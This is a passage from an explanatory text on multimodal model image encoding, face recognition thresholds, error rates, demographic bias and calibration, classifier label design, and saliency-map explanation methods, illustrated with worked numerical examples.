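| Qwen2.5-VL | 14 pixels | 4 | 1,024 | 14 mm | *VTCBench* |
| Kimi-VL | 14 pixels | 4 | 1,024 | 14 mm | *VTCBench* |
| Qwen3-VL | 16 pixels | 4 | 784 | 16 mm | *VTCBench* |

Gemma 3 uses only slightly more tokens than the 196 patches of the small version, but its encoder processes 16 times as many pixels before it averages. Qwen3-VL recovers some detail in another way, by passing vectors from several layers of the encoder, not only the last, into several layers of the language model (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025).

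Developers often cap the number of tokens per image to reduce computation. *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026) sets the limit at about 3,000 for a still picture, although the encoder could handle more. *GroundAnything* (2026) allows 1,024 in a smaller model built on Kimi K3's encoder. But more tokens do not always help. *SemVink* (2025) tested models on pictures containing a hidden second image, which people notice when they step back. The models missed the hidden image at full resolution but recognised it in a smaller version of the picture.

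### Codebooks

The other way to add a picture is to turn each patch into a code number, so that it resembles a word in a fixed vocabulary. An encoder first computes a vector *z* for the patch. The system then searches a codebook, a learned list of vectors, for the entry closest to *z* and passes on only its number:

code = the *j* for which the squared distance from *z* to entry *j* is smallest

Suppose a codebook contains (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), and a patch has the vector (0.8, 0.3). The closest entry is (1, 0), and the error is its distance from the patch's vector, 0.36. In residual quantisation, a second codebook encodes the remainder, (−0.2, 0.3). If its closest entry is (−0.25, 0.25), the two entries add up to (0.75, 0.25), and the error falls to 0.07.

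Codes are attractive because a model can produce them as well as read them. It learns to predict the next code in the same way as the next word, and a decoder turns the predicted codes into a picture. *LongCat-Next* (2026) applies this method to text, pictures and sound in one model. Its developers at Meituan report that it answers questions about pictures better than a Qwen3-VL model that also uses about 3 billion weights at a time.

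The drawback is that a short code leaves out detail. *L* codebooks with *C* entries each supply *L* × log₂ *C* bits per patch. One codebook with 16,384 entries supplies 14 bits, while the raw pixels of a 16-pixel patch take up 6,144. Zou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Discrete Tokens Serve as Semantically Lossless Representations of Visual Signals?*, measured the effect by giving the same language model the same picture features, either as codes or as continuous vectors:

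| Form of the picture | Bits per patch | Average score on eight tests | Reading text, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 codebook | 14 | 51.2 | 367 |
| 2 residual codebooks | 28 | 59.8 | 563 |
| 8 residual codebooks | 112 | 64.0 | 652 |
| 16 residual codebooks | 224 | 64.0 | 649 |
| 16 parallel codebooks | 224 | 65.3 | 663 |
| Continuous vectors | – | 64.6 | 676 |

With one codebook, the model loses almost half its score for reading text, so it would probably misread the woman's badge. Using eight codebooks removes most of that loss. Further residual codebooks add little because each encodes only a smaller remainder. Zou and colleagues therefore gave every codebook its own mixture of the whole vector, which produced the best average score, 0.7 points above that of the continuous vectors. Since the codes are computed from those vectors, they cannot contain more information, so the lead must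 come from training or chance.

A code's numerical error was a poor guide to its usefulness. Keeping four of eight residual codebooks, without the coarse first one, gave about nine times the error of a single codebook but raised the average score from 51.2 to 60.7. The language model learns a new vector for each code instead of receiving the rebuilt vectors, so it can use any distinction that the codes preserve.

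Zou and colleagues' model, trained on far more data, beat Qwen3-VL-8B on 5 of 15 scores and lost on 10. The losses ranged from 0.7 points on questions about documents to 15 on a hard test of reasoning. The results are close enough to show that codes can carry fine detail, though continuous vectors keep a small advantage for understanding images. *Compression Tells Intelligence* (2026), a survey, finds that continuous vectors still dominate for understanding, while codes suit models that also generate pictures. *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026) describes a model that uses continuous vectors to read pictures and codes to make them.

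### What multimodal models miss

Models that write fluently about pictures can fail at simple visual tasks. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) lists failures at counting the legs of a three-legged chicken, judging whether two circles overlap, and matching pictures to captions that use similar words in a different arrangement. In *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026), researchers altered classic optical illusions so that the right answer changed, and many models kept giving the original answer.

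Detail can be lost at the connector. Li and colleagues trained a separate network to rebuild the patch vectors from the connector's output and measured the error at each patch. When asked for the fifth number in a photograph, LLaVA answered 18 instead of 8, and patches showing the 8 were among the ten that the network rebuilt worst. Across many photographs, LLaVA and Idefics2 gave fewer right answers when the error was high in the patches relevant to the question, but Qwen2.5-VL showed no such pattern. A high error may also mean only that the rebuilding network was too weak.

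A connector can change the vectors greatly without making them less useful. Li and colleagues compared each picture's closest neighbours before and after the connector. About half of the neighbours stayed the same in LLaVA and Idefics2, but only about a tenth did in Qwen2.5-VL. Yet when they used the vectors to search for birds of the same species, the share of searches with a correct result in the first five rose from 12% before the connector to 26% after it for Qwen2.5-VL, while it fell from 22% to 17% for LLaVA and from 31% to 25% for Idefics2.

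### Missing evidence or unused evidence

If a model describes the woman's red scarf as green, its encoder may have failed to record the colour, or its language model may have failed to use it. The answer alone doesn't show which happened, so researchers look for evidence with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict one property from a network's activations.

In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) tested vision-language models on six visual tasks, including matching a reference point to one of four marked points. The models often scored close to chance, although their encoders' vectors contained enough information to answer. Probes at every layer were about equally accurate, so the information was not lost as it passed through the model. Better prompts helped only a little. Fu and colleagues concluded that the bottleneck was the language model's ability to interpret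 the vectors.

*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) tested six models on 83 examples for which altering the picture hardly affected the answer. Probes on the models' encoders distinguished altered from unaltered pictures with 72% to 79% accuracy, but guessing would score 50%, and the researchers chose the examples because one of the models had ignored the changes. The result is also weaker evidence than it looks that the encoders captured the information needed to answer, since a probe can detect from a vector that a picture has changed even if the vector doesn't contain the answer.

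In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) looked for the answer to a question about a picture in the picture tokens. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects in about 6,000 photographs. For each picture token in the object's region, they used the language model's output layer to rank all the words in its vocabulary. If "red" ranks above "green" and the other colours, the token contains evidence for red. Their probe combines these rankings across layers, and a separate probe checks that the model has located the object. The picture comes before the question in the input, so the picture tokens cannot have got the answer from the question's wording.

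The probes found the evidence in 84.4% of LLaVA's wrong answers and 70.0% of Qwen's. A probe can raise false alarms, so the researchers also calculated a lower bound. They added noise to each object and counted how often the probes then found nothing. They assumed that the probes would find nothing at least as often when the evidence was truly missing:

share of errors with evidence present ≥ 1 − (rate of finding nothing, original pictures) ÷ (rate of finding nothing, noisy pictures)

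For LLaVA, the first rate is 15.6% and the published bound implies a second rate of about 69%, which gives 1 − 0.156 ÷ 0.69, or roughly 77.5%. For Qwen, the bound is 61.0%.

Most errors of this kind therefore arise after encoding, at least in these two fairly small models. Veikherman and colleagues did not test counting, small text or spatial relations, so the finding does not cover them. For small text, the codebook results show that how the picture is encoded can matter a great deal.

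If the evidence is present but unused, directing the language model to it should help. Veikherman and colleagues increased the attention from the words to the object's region, which corrected 25.2% of the errors where the probes had found evidence and 12% of the others. The difference supports the diagnosis, but about three quarters of the errors in the first group remained. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the later layers of several models focus on the right region even when the answer is wrong, and that highlighting this region improves accuracy in four model families.

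It is less clear why models don't use the evidence. A model may rely instead on what it has learned from text, such as that chickens have two legs. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* proposes that picture and word vectors never fully align, so a model may fail to recognise something that both its vision and language parts have learned if the paired training examples don't include it. In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues studied two-step questions, such as where the person in a photograph was born, which require a model to identify the person and then recall the fact. Many models recall fewer facts this way than their underlying language models do from text.

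## Turning scores into decisions and labels

At a passport desk, a system compares a traveler's new photograph with her stored template and returns a similarity score, say 0.6. A person or a rule must then convert that score into a decision: "same person" or "different people". Similarly, someone has to decide what to do with the probabilities a classifier assigns to its labels.

### What a score of 0.6 means

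A cosine similarity of 0.6 means the angle between the two vectors is about 53 degrees. Encoders differ in how often they produce such an angle for photographs of the same person, and many developers use other scales. According to NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), some scores run from 0 to 1, others from 0 to 100 or from 300 to 10,000, and their meaning often changes from one version of an algorithm to the next. NIST warns against reading any of these scores as the probability of a match.

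Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, compares two photographs of John Lennon, taken about five years apart, using four algorithms:

| Algorithm | Score | Share of different-person pairs that score as high | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia, 2024 | 6803.72 | under 1 in 2 million | strong match |
| Paravision, 2025 | 0.4118 | under 1 in 2 million | strong match |
| NEC, 2014 | 0.562 | 1 in 500 | failed match |
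| Cogent, 2014 | 2521 | about 1 in 2 | failed match |

A score of 0.41 from one algorithm is strong evidence of a match, while 0.56 from another is too weak to count as one. The third column puts the scores on a common scale, but neither the raw scores nor the rescaled ones give the probability that the photographs show the same man, because that also depends on how likely a match was before the comparison.

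Suppose 95% of same-person pairs and 1 in 10,000 different-person pairs score 0.6 or more. If 1 traveller in 1,000 carries someone else's passport, a million travellers include 999,000 genuine holders, of whom about 949,000 reach 0.6. On average, only 0.1 of the 1,000 impostors reach it, so almost every such score is a true match. Real impostors are more likely to reach 0.6, because they choose passports of people who look like them. Suppose instead that an investigator compares one photograph with a million people, only one of whom is the right person. The right person has a 95% chance of reaching 0.6, but about 100 strangers also reach it, so fewer than 1% of the scores at or above 0.6 are true matches.

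### Two errors and one threshold

The usual rule is a threshold: the system declares a match if the score reaches it. Two error rates describe the result.

- **The false match rate** is the share of comparisons between different people that score at or above the threshold.
- **The false non-match rate** is the share of comparisons between photographs of one person that score below it.

To measure them, a tester runs the algorithm on many pairs whose identities are known and counts the errors. NIST pairs people of similar age, sex and ethnicity for the false match rate, since an impostor who differs from the passport holder in all three is too easy to reject. With invented figures for 1,000 same-person pairs and a million different-person pairs, the results might be:

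| Threshold | Same-person pairs rejected | False non-match rate | Different-person pairs accepted | False match rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5 | 0.5% | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.4 | 12 | 1.2% | 50 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 4% | 1 | 1 in a million |

Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.5 removes 999 false matches but rejects 35 more genuine pairs. Only a better encoder or better photographs can reduce both kinds of error at once.

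The right balance between false matches and false rejections depends on who uses the system and whom its mistakes harm. Grother notes that Apple claims a false match rate of about one in a million for unlocking a phone by face. An owner who is rejected can try again or type a passcode. When a pharmacist uses a face check to open a drug cabinet, nearly every attempt is genuine, but a false match could enable theft. At a stadium that checks tens of thousands of visitors against a list of banned people, nearly every comparison involves someone who isn't on the list. NIST points out that false matches there harm bystanders.

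### Searching a gallery

An operator who searches for the woman in a gallery of a million people makes a million comparisons at once. Suppose she isn't in the gallery, and the threshold gives a false match rate of one in a million. The expected number of false matches is 1,000,000 × 0.000001 = 1. For a search to return nobody, all million comparisons must avoid a false match, so if they are independent, the probability of at least one is

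1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 = 0.63

About 37% of such searches return nobody, 37% return one stranger and 26% return two or more. To reduce false alarms to 1 search in 1,000, the operator would need a threshold with a false match rate of about one in a billion. That stricter threshold would also miss more of the people who are in the gallery.

Small galleries have the same problem if enough people walk past the camera. NIST's example is a casino with a list of 500 known cheats and a false match rate of one in a million. Each visitor has a 1 in 2,000 chance of triggering a false alarm, so 10,000 visitors a day produce about five false alarms.

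The formula fails for some systems. Certain algorithms adjust each score according to the other scores in the search, and others organise the gallery in advance to avoid comparing the photograph with everyone in it. For some of these, the rate of false alarms stays roughly constant as the gallery grows. NIST therefore advises testing searches directly instead of predicting their errors from one-to-one results.

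Many investigators use no threshold. They ask for the eight most similar faces, for example, and the system returns eight whether or not the person is in the gallery. The false alarm rate for people who aren't in the gallery is therefore 100%. The first candidate can also look convincing. With the figures in the table above, about one stranger in a million scores 0.5 or more, so the highest score among a million strangers will typically be about 0.5, well above a threshold of 0.4. A larger gallery tends to produce a wrong first candidate who looks even more like the person being searched for.

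A threshold protects against this only if the operator keeps to it. Grother describes a search that returns nothing at a threshold of 45. The investigator may then lower it to 42 and get two leads, scoring 43.1 and 42.8. If the investigator keeps lowering the threshold, the search will eventually return a candidate for anyone. The operator's handling of a lead also matters a great deal. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States up to March 2026.

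### How accurate current systems are

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the main independent tests. Developers submit algorithms to its Face Recognition Technology Evaluation, and NIST runs them on photographs the developers never see.

The best systems rarely miss a person who is in the gallery. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) gives a miss rate of 0.15% for an NEC algorithm, and Kim and colleagues cite 0.13% with a gallery of 12.4 million. They say the second figure comes from matching visa portraits against border photographs, but NIST's 12-million gallery consists of police mugshots, so it may come from the mugshot test instead. In August, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced top performance in the latest one-to-many evaluation, though this is the vendor's own account.

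Grother added a 2004 portrait of himself to a gallery of 12 million other people and searched it with later pictures of himself, using ten algorithms in the 2026 version. Searches with a full profile from 2014 and a photograph from 2021 ranked him first with a high score. This is anecdotal evidence from one man, but it shows how much change in pose and age current systems can tolerate.

For one-to-one comparison, Grother tracks false non-matches at a threshold that gives a false match rate of one in a million. One developer's algorithms improved broadly between 2017 and 2026. The remaining errors come from very poor photographs, long gaps in time, children and injuries.

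In general, he says, a search will succeed if the algorithm is recent and among the best, the person is in the gallery, the stored picture isn't too old, nobody has manipulated the new one, and the system can handle its quality. He adds exceptions for twins, covered faces and deliberate attacks, among others. Ageing can also make a search fail. In a test with 1.6 million photographs taken at airport entry, a 2024 algorithm from Clearview AI missed 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men whose stored photograph was taken in their early teens and whose new one was taken ten years later.

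Poor pictures can cause false matches too. In Grother's comparisons of faces only 32 by 24 pixels in size, different people get high scores. Turned heads raise both error rates. A threshold chosen on good portraits can therefore let through far more strangers than planned when the pictures come from a street camera.

### Differences between groups

A single false match rate also hides differences between groups of people. The one-to-one test behind NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, with results updated in March 2025, compares high-quality frontal portraits, and NIST sets each algorithm's threshold to give an overall false match rate of 0.00003, or 1 in 33,000. For one algorithm from the company Innovatrics, NIST's slides of December 2025 give false match rates of about 1 in 16,000 between Polish men aged 20 to 35, 1 in 200 between Kenyan women aged 20 or under, and 1 in 72 between Nigerian women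 over 65. The rate for the Nigerian women is over 200 times the rate for the Polish men.

NIST's one-to-many test uses visa-style portraits to search border photographs of about 350,000 people. NIST sets the threshold so that 0.2% of searches for Eastern European women who aren't in those photographs return a false match. With one algorithm, the rate for East Asian women was roughly 40%, about 200 times as high. With another, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women.

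Part of the 200-fold difference comes from the gallery, which contains 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 Eastern European women. Most false matches occur within a group, so an East Asian woman has about 3.4 times as many chances to be falsely matched. Dividing 200 by 3.4 gives a difference of about 60-fold per comparison. NIST reports a rate 19 times higher for West African women, but the gallery has only 10,675 of them, so the difference per comparison is larger, at about 50-fold.

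A group can account for most of the false matches even if it is a minority in the gallery. In NIST's example, the gallery holds 20,000 women and 80,000 men, with false match rates of 1 in 100,000 between women, 1 in 10 million between men and zero between the sexes. A woman who isn't in the gallery has about a 20% chance of a false match, while a man who isn't in it has a 0.8% chance.

The two kinds of error have different causes. Missed matches depend heavily on photography. A badly lit picture of dark skin may be underexposed, and a fixed camera photographs very tall people from below. Better cameras and lighting can reduce these errors. False match rates differ between groups even when the portraits are excellent, because the algorithm gives higher similarity scores to two different people from some groups than from others. This is possibly because its training data contained too few people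 from those groups. NIST finds that these differences are much larger than the differences in missed matches.

Face recognition algorithms can be accurate without large differences in false match rates between demographic groups. NIST (2019) found that the most equitable one-to-many algorithms were also among the most accurate, and some developers have since reduced the differences. A buyer can also set the match threshold to suit the group with the highest false match rate. This protects that group from false matches but causes more missed matches for everyone, because systems usually apply one threshold to every photograph.

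### Calibration

A classifier's softmax output looks easier to use than a similarity score, but its numbers are trustworthy as probabilities only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that answers it gives with a probability of 0.8 are right 80% of the time, and likewise for other values. Suppose a network labels 1,000 photographs as "glasses" or "no glasses", and a tester groups its answers by the probability it gave them:

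| Average probability | Photographs | Right answers | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 200 | 110 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 0.80 | 300 | 210 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.95 | 500 | 440 | 0.88 | 0.07 |

Weighting each gap by its share of the photographs gives the expected calibration error:

0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.07 = 0.075

The network's confidence scores exceed its accuracy by 7.5 percentage points on average. If a passport office accepts answers at 0.95 and expects 25 errors in the last group, it will get 60.

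The standard correction, temperature scaling, divides the raw outputs by a constant before softmax. The raw values 2, 1 and 0 from the earlier three-person example gave probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Dividing them by 2 first gives 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. The order stays the same, so the chosen label does too, but its probability is lower. Engineers choose the constant that makes the probabilities best fit a set of labelled examples kept out of training.

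Guo and colleagues popularised the method in 2017, after finding that the accurate deep networks of the time were badly overconfident. On a test with 100 categories of small pictures, the method reduced one residual network's calibration error from 16.5 to 1.3 percentage points. In 2021, Minderer and colleagues found that newer image models, including vision transformers, were much better calibrated without correction, so greater accuracy doesn't have to lead to overconfidence.

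Calibration can still be lost later. OpenAI reported in 2023 that further training to make its language model GPT-4 a useful assistant raised the model's calibration error on a multiple-choice test from 0.7 to 7.4 percentage points. Ovadia and colleagues showed in 2019 that calibration worsens as pictures become blurred or noisy, even after temperature scaling on clean ones. So an office that tests its glasses detector on studio portraits has to test it again on phone photographs.

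### The labels someone wrote down

Even a perfectly calibrated classifier can only choose among the labels it has. If the choices are "glasses" and "no glasses", a photo of a woman wearing an eye patch gets one of those two labels. An "other" label helps only if the training examples cover enough of what might fall under it.

Models such as CLIP let an operator write new labels at any time, but the answer still depends on which labels are on the list. Radford and colleagues tested CLIP on portraits with a list that combined labels for race and gender with crime-related labels such as "thief" and non-human ones such as "animal". CLIP gave crime-related or non-human labels to 35.0% of children aged 3 to 9. When the researchers added the label "child" and kept the encoder and photographs the same, the share fell to 4.3%. The first list had no suitable word for a child, so the highest score often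 went to an unsuitable one.

ImageNet, a picture collection used to train many vision models, shows how such lists are made. Its builders took their categories from WordNet, a database of English words, and paid people online to sort web pictures into them. The "person" branch had 2,832 categories, including slurs and judgements of character. In 2019, the artist Trevor Paglen and the researcher Kate Crawford put a classifier trained on this branch online, where visitors uploaded portraits of themselves and saw the labels it assigned them.

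The ImageNet team was already reviewing the branch of categories that describe people. Yang and colleagues marked 1,593 of them as offensive or sensitive, and the team removed them. They then asked people how easily each of the remaining 1,239 brought a picture to mind, and only 158 were rated easy enough to picture. Nobody can see philanthropy in a face, so a network trained on a harmless label like "philanthropist" learns whatever the pictures happen to share, perhaps age or a suit. ImageNet's well-known 1,000-category test was hardly affected, because only three of its categories describe people.

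**Gender.** Labeling faces "male" or "female" by program assumes that there are only two values and appearance reveals them. Scheuerman and colleagues tested commercial services in 2019 and found they were right for about 98% of women and men who weren't transgender, 87% of trans women and 71% of trans men. They were wrong for everyone who was neither a man nor a woman, because the services had no label for them. More training photographs can improve accuracy for the first three groups but not for this one. Official records don't settle every case either, since about 1,000 people in NIST's gallery have photographs recorded under different sexes. NIST attributes this to typing errors or a change in what people reported.

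In 2020, Google stopped labelling people as "man" or "woman" in its image service, partly because appearance doesn't determine gender. Defenders of such labels say they are useful for counting, such as measuring women's share of screen time in a film, where errors on individuals matter less. Amazon's documentation recommends its gender labels for such totals and advises against using them for decisions about individuals. Labels also help to expose unfairness. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru had to label faces by gender and skin type themselves to show, in 2018, that commercial gender classifiers were wrong for up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. NIST similarly needs records of sex and country of birth to find differences in false matches between groups. But keeping these records for testing doesn't require a product that predicts people's gender.

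Many emotion classifiers use a short list of labels, typically anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise, taken from the psychologist Paul Ekman's work. In a 2019 review, Barrett and colleagues concluded that faces don't reliably reveal these emotions. People scowl only about 30% of the time when they are angry, and they also scowl when they concentrate or have a stomach ache. If the training labels are people's judgements of pictures, a network can learn to predict those judgements very well without learning what the people pictured felt.

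Defenders of such labels can cite a 2021 study in which Cowen and colleagues used a network to analyse six million videos from 144 countries. They found that 16 types of facial expression tended to occur in similar situations around the world, such as weddings or sports events. Expressions therefore carry information about what is happening, although the study didn't measure the feelings of the people in the videos, and its network had learned the expressions from human ratings. The labels also have practical uses, such as helping blind people, whose sighted companions make the same guesses all the time. Microsoft withdrew emotion and gender labels from general sale in 2022 but kept such features available for an app that describes surroundings to blind people. Since February 2025, European Union law has prohibited systems that infer emotions at work and in schools, except for medical and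 safety purposes.

A designer can also choose labels that describe facial movements without interpreting them, such as "brow lowered" or "lip corners raised" from Ekman and Wallace Friesen's Facial Action Coding System. An operator can check "brow lowered" by looking at the woman's photograph, but someone would have to ask her whether she was angry.

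## Explaining a single decision

Suppose the passport system gives the woman's two photographs a score of 0.6 and declares a match, and the operator wants to know why. The score reached the threshold, but knowing that gives the operator nothing to check against the photographs. Most work on better explanations has produced heat maps, which colour each part of a photograph according to its influence on the score. Some researchers have trained models to produce written explanations, and others have redesigned the recognition system so that people can see directly how it reaches a score.

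### How a heat map measures influence

There are several ways to measure influence, and they can disagree even on a picture of four pixels. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, and a very simple matcher calculates

score = 0.6 − 0.6 × left eye − 0.1 × right eye + 0.2 × left cheek + 0.1 × right cheek

For the woman's picture the score is 0.69. The last two columns show how far it falls if someone paints one pixel black (0) or grey (0.5):

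| Pixel | Brightness | Size of gradient | Fall when black | Fall when grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left eye | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.12 | 0.18 |
| Right eye | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.04 | 0.01 |
| Left cheek | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Right cheek | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.04 |

A pixel's gradient is how much the score changes per unit of change in the pixel's brightness. Training programs calculate the same quantity for weights. A gradient map, also called a saliency map, shows it for each pixel, with the weights held fixed. In this example, the map highlights the left eye.

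Gradient maps of real networks tend to look speckled. SmoothGrad reduces this by averaging the maps from many copies of the photograph with random noise added. Gradients also miss features whose effect has levelled off. If a score has reached its maximum, darkening one eye slightly may change nothing, even though covering both eyes would lower the score. Integrated gradients addresses this by adding up the gradients along a series of pictures that runs from a blank one to the photograph.

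Occlusion covers one patch of the image at a time and records how far the score falls. With black patches, covering the left cheek lowers the score most, while covering the left eye raises it, because this matcher gives dark eyes higher scores. With grey patches, covering the left eye lowers the score most. Both results are correct, but each describes the effect of covering the face with a particular shade.

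Grad-CAM uses the results of the filters in a network's last convolutional layer, where each filter has one result for each position on a coarse grid:

weight of a filter = average, over all positions, of the gradient of the score with respect to the filter's result there

map = ReLU(sum over filters of weight × result at each position)

In a small example, two filters each produce results on a 2 by 2 grid. The first has 4 and 0 in the top row, 1 and 0 in the bottom row, and a weight of 0.5. The second has 0 and 2 in the top row, 1 and 3 in the bottom row, and a weight of −0.2. The weighted sums are 2 and −0.4 in the top row and 0.3 and −0.6 in the bottom row. ReLU sets the negative sums to zero, and the map highlights the top left, where the sum is largest. In a typical face network the grid is 7 by 7, and a program stretches it over the 112-pixel crop, so each cell covers about 28 mm of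 the woman's face.

### When the output is a comparison

Researchers first developed these maps for classifiers, which take one picture at a time. A face matcher's score depends on two photographs, so the map for the woman's new photograph can change when the system compares it with a different stored photograph. The operator may also want to see which parts make the two photographs similar and which make them different.

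Grad-CAM works poorly on face networks because it averages each filter's gradients over all positions. That suits a classifier that also averages its last grid, but face networks usually give every position its own weights. If a filter's gradient is 0.6 at the nose and −0.6 at the chin, the average is zero and the filter disappears from the map.

Zhang and Günther (2026), in *FAME*, found a further problem with stretching the grid. In deep face networks, cells in the top row responded mainly to the centre of the face, so a stretched map may highlight the forehead when the information came from the nose. Their own method works on the pixels directly:

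1. Keep the embedding of the stored photograph fixed.
2. Calculate how each pixel of the new photograph affects the similarity.
3. Change every pixel slightly in the direction that lowers the similarity, with larger changes for more influential pixels.
4. Repeat this 500 times, then map how much each pixel has changed and blur the result.

When the same procedure is run to raise the similarity, it marks the parts that count against a match. When people in the test photographs wore scarves, the map of similar regions concentrated on the eyes and forehead, and the map of dissimilar regions marked the scarf.

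The procedure began as a way to fool networks with small changes to a picture. The pixels that are easiest to exploit may not be the ones that carry the most information about identity, so a map that looks sensible does not necessarily show which pixels are most informative.

### Does the map depend on the network?

A program that draws the outlines of a face would also produce a sensible-looking map, without using the recognition network. To test whether a map depends on the network, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the last layer and working back. A map that explains what the network has learned should then change a great deal.

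Gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed the test because their maps changed when the researchers randomised the network's layers. Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients at each ReLU, produced nearly the same map no matter how many layers were randomised. With integrated gradients, people could still make out the bird from the photograph, although the pattern of positive and negative values had changed almost completely. In another test, the researchers trained networks on randomly shuffled labels, so the networks could only have memorised their answers. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the pictures.

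Later work made the results harder to interpret. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that when a picture contains only one object, a trained network and a random one may both respond to that object. They trained a network on pairs of side-by-side pictures, such as an espresso and a baboon, in which only one picture determined the label. Guided Backpropagation now highlighted the relevant picture for the trained network and both pictures for the random one. An aligned crop presents the same problem as a single-object picture because the face almost fills it.

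Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that a map of pure random noise scores very well on the randomisation test, because two noisy maps never resemble each other. They also found that Guided Backpropagation beat plain gradients when they covered the highlighted regions and measured the effect on the output. Randomising only the last layers leaves the earlier filters intact, so even an accurate map should keep some of its structure. The test can therefore expose a map that does not depend on the network, but cannot rank the maps that pass.

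An explanation method could produce plausible maps for faces by highlighting the centre of every crop, regardless of what the network had learned. *Towards A Comprehensive Visual Saliency Explanation Framework for AI-based Face Recognition Systems* (2024) checked CorrRISE, a method that covers random patches and records which ones go with a lower similarity, by running it on a network with random weights. The maps became meaningless, as they should. Zhang and Günther reported no such check for FAME.

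### Deletion and insertion

A deletion test removes the pixels the map ranks as most important first and records how fast the score falls. An insertion test starts from a blank picture and adds pixels in the same order. If the map is right, the score should fall quickly in the first test and rise quickly in the second.

Zhang and Günther removed or added pixels in the new photograph, left the stored one alone, and measured how many pairs the system still judged correctly. These are the average accuracies over the whole process for their deepest network, on pairs with one frontal and one profile view:

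| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Seconds per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 85.2% | 0.5 |
| Grad-CAM without averaging | 59.3% | 94.4% | 0.7 |
| CorrRISE | 56.3% | 96.1% | 10.6 |
| FAME | 55.8% | 96.2% | 3.0 |

FAME's lead over CorrRISE is tiny, and CorrRISE scored better on the deletion metric for surveillance images taken from a distance. FAME's lead over ordinary Grad-CAM is large enough to matter.

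Both tests have a serious flaw, because they feed the network pictures unlike any in its training data. Blacking out parts of a face creates sharp edges, and the score may fall because of those edges, not because the hidden pixels were important. Blurring avoids the edges, but modern networks can often recognise blurred faces.

The result of a deletion test also depends on what replaces the deleted pixels. In the four-pixel example, the gradient map puts the left eye first, while the map made with black patches puts the left cheek first. Blacking out the eye raises the score to 0.81 and blacking out the cheek lowers it to 0.53, so the map that puts the cheek first does better when the test uses black. With grey, the scores are 0.51 and 0.63, so the gradient map does better. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, proved that this happens even in models that only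 calculate a weighted sum. With zeros, the best methods include occlusion and integrated gradients, while with random noise they are plain gradients and SmoothGrad.

The deletion rankings of more than 15 methods also changed with the fill on a standard residual network. Insertion rankings were steadier, but 80% of the insertion score came from highly unnatural pictures. Picard and colleagues also found that the network often classified pictures containing only fill with high confidence. They proposed generating a fill for each network that leaves its second-to-last layer at zero, which reduced the problem but did not remove it.

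Hooker and colleagues had earlier retrained the network on pictures with the pixels ranked as important removed, so that it would be used to the gaps. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) reports that several methods did little better on this test than a random ranking of pixels. But a retrained network may use different cues from the original. Another test, ROAD, avoids retraining by filling the gaps with less conspicuous values. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) shows that these tests often rank the same methods differently.

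Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, compared 13 explanation methods on eight networks and found that the methods' rankings on convolutional networks did not reliably carry over to vision transformers. Grad-CAM and a close variant scored best at placing their highlights inside a box drawn around the object, but a stricter test using the object's exact outline showed that most of this advantage came from the box test being too easy.

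*Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) recommends comparing an explanation map with the best trivial alternative instead of a random map. For faces, that could be a patch over the eyes and nose that is the same for everybody. A method that does no better than the patch reveals little about the particular match being explained.

Formal logic can replace such experiments with a proof. In *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026) compute conditions that guarantee a network's answer for every input that meets them. In the four-pixel example, the score is at least 0.6 whenever the left eye's brightness is at most 0.2, the right eye's is at most 0.4 and the left cheek's is at least 0.8, regardless of the right cheek. For real networks the conditions are long and complicated, and the image tests used handwritten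 digits and traffic signs, which are much simpler than faces.

### Where, but not what

Even an accurate heat map shows only where the influential pixels are. If it highlights the woman's eyes, the network may have responded to their shape, their colour, the distance between them or a reflection in her glasses. In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin illustrated the problem with a photograph of a husky. The map explaining why a network classified it as a husky looked much like the map explaining why it might be a flute.

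A map is a poor way to catch a false match, because it may highlight the eyes both when the system correctly matches the woman with herself and when it wrongly matches her with her sister. To find out which property of the eyes mattered, someone has to change one property at a time, for instance by recolouring the irises, and encode the photograph again. Zang and colleagues used this method when they erased a twin's mole.

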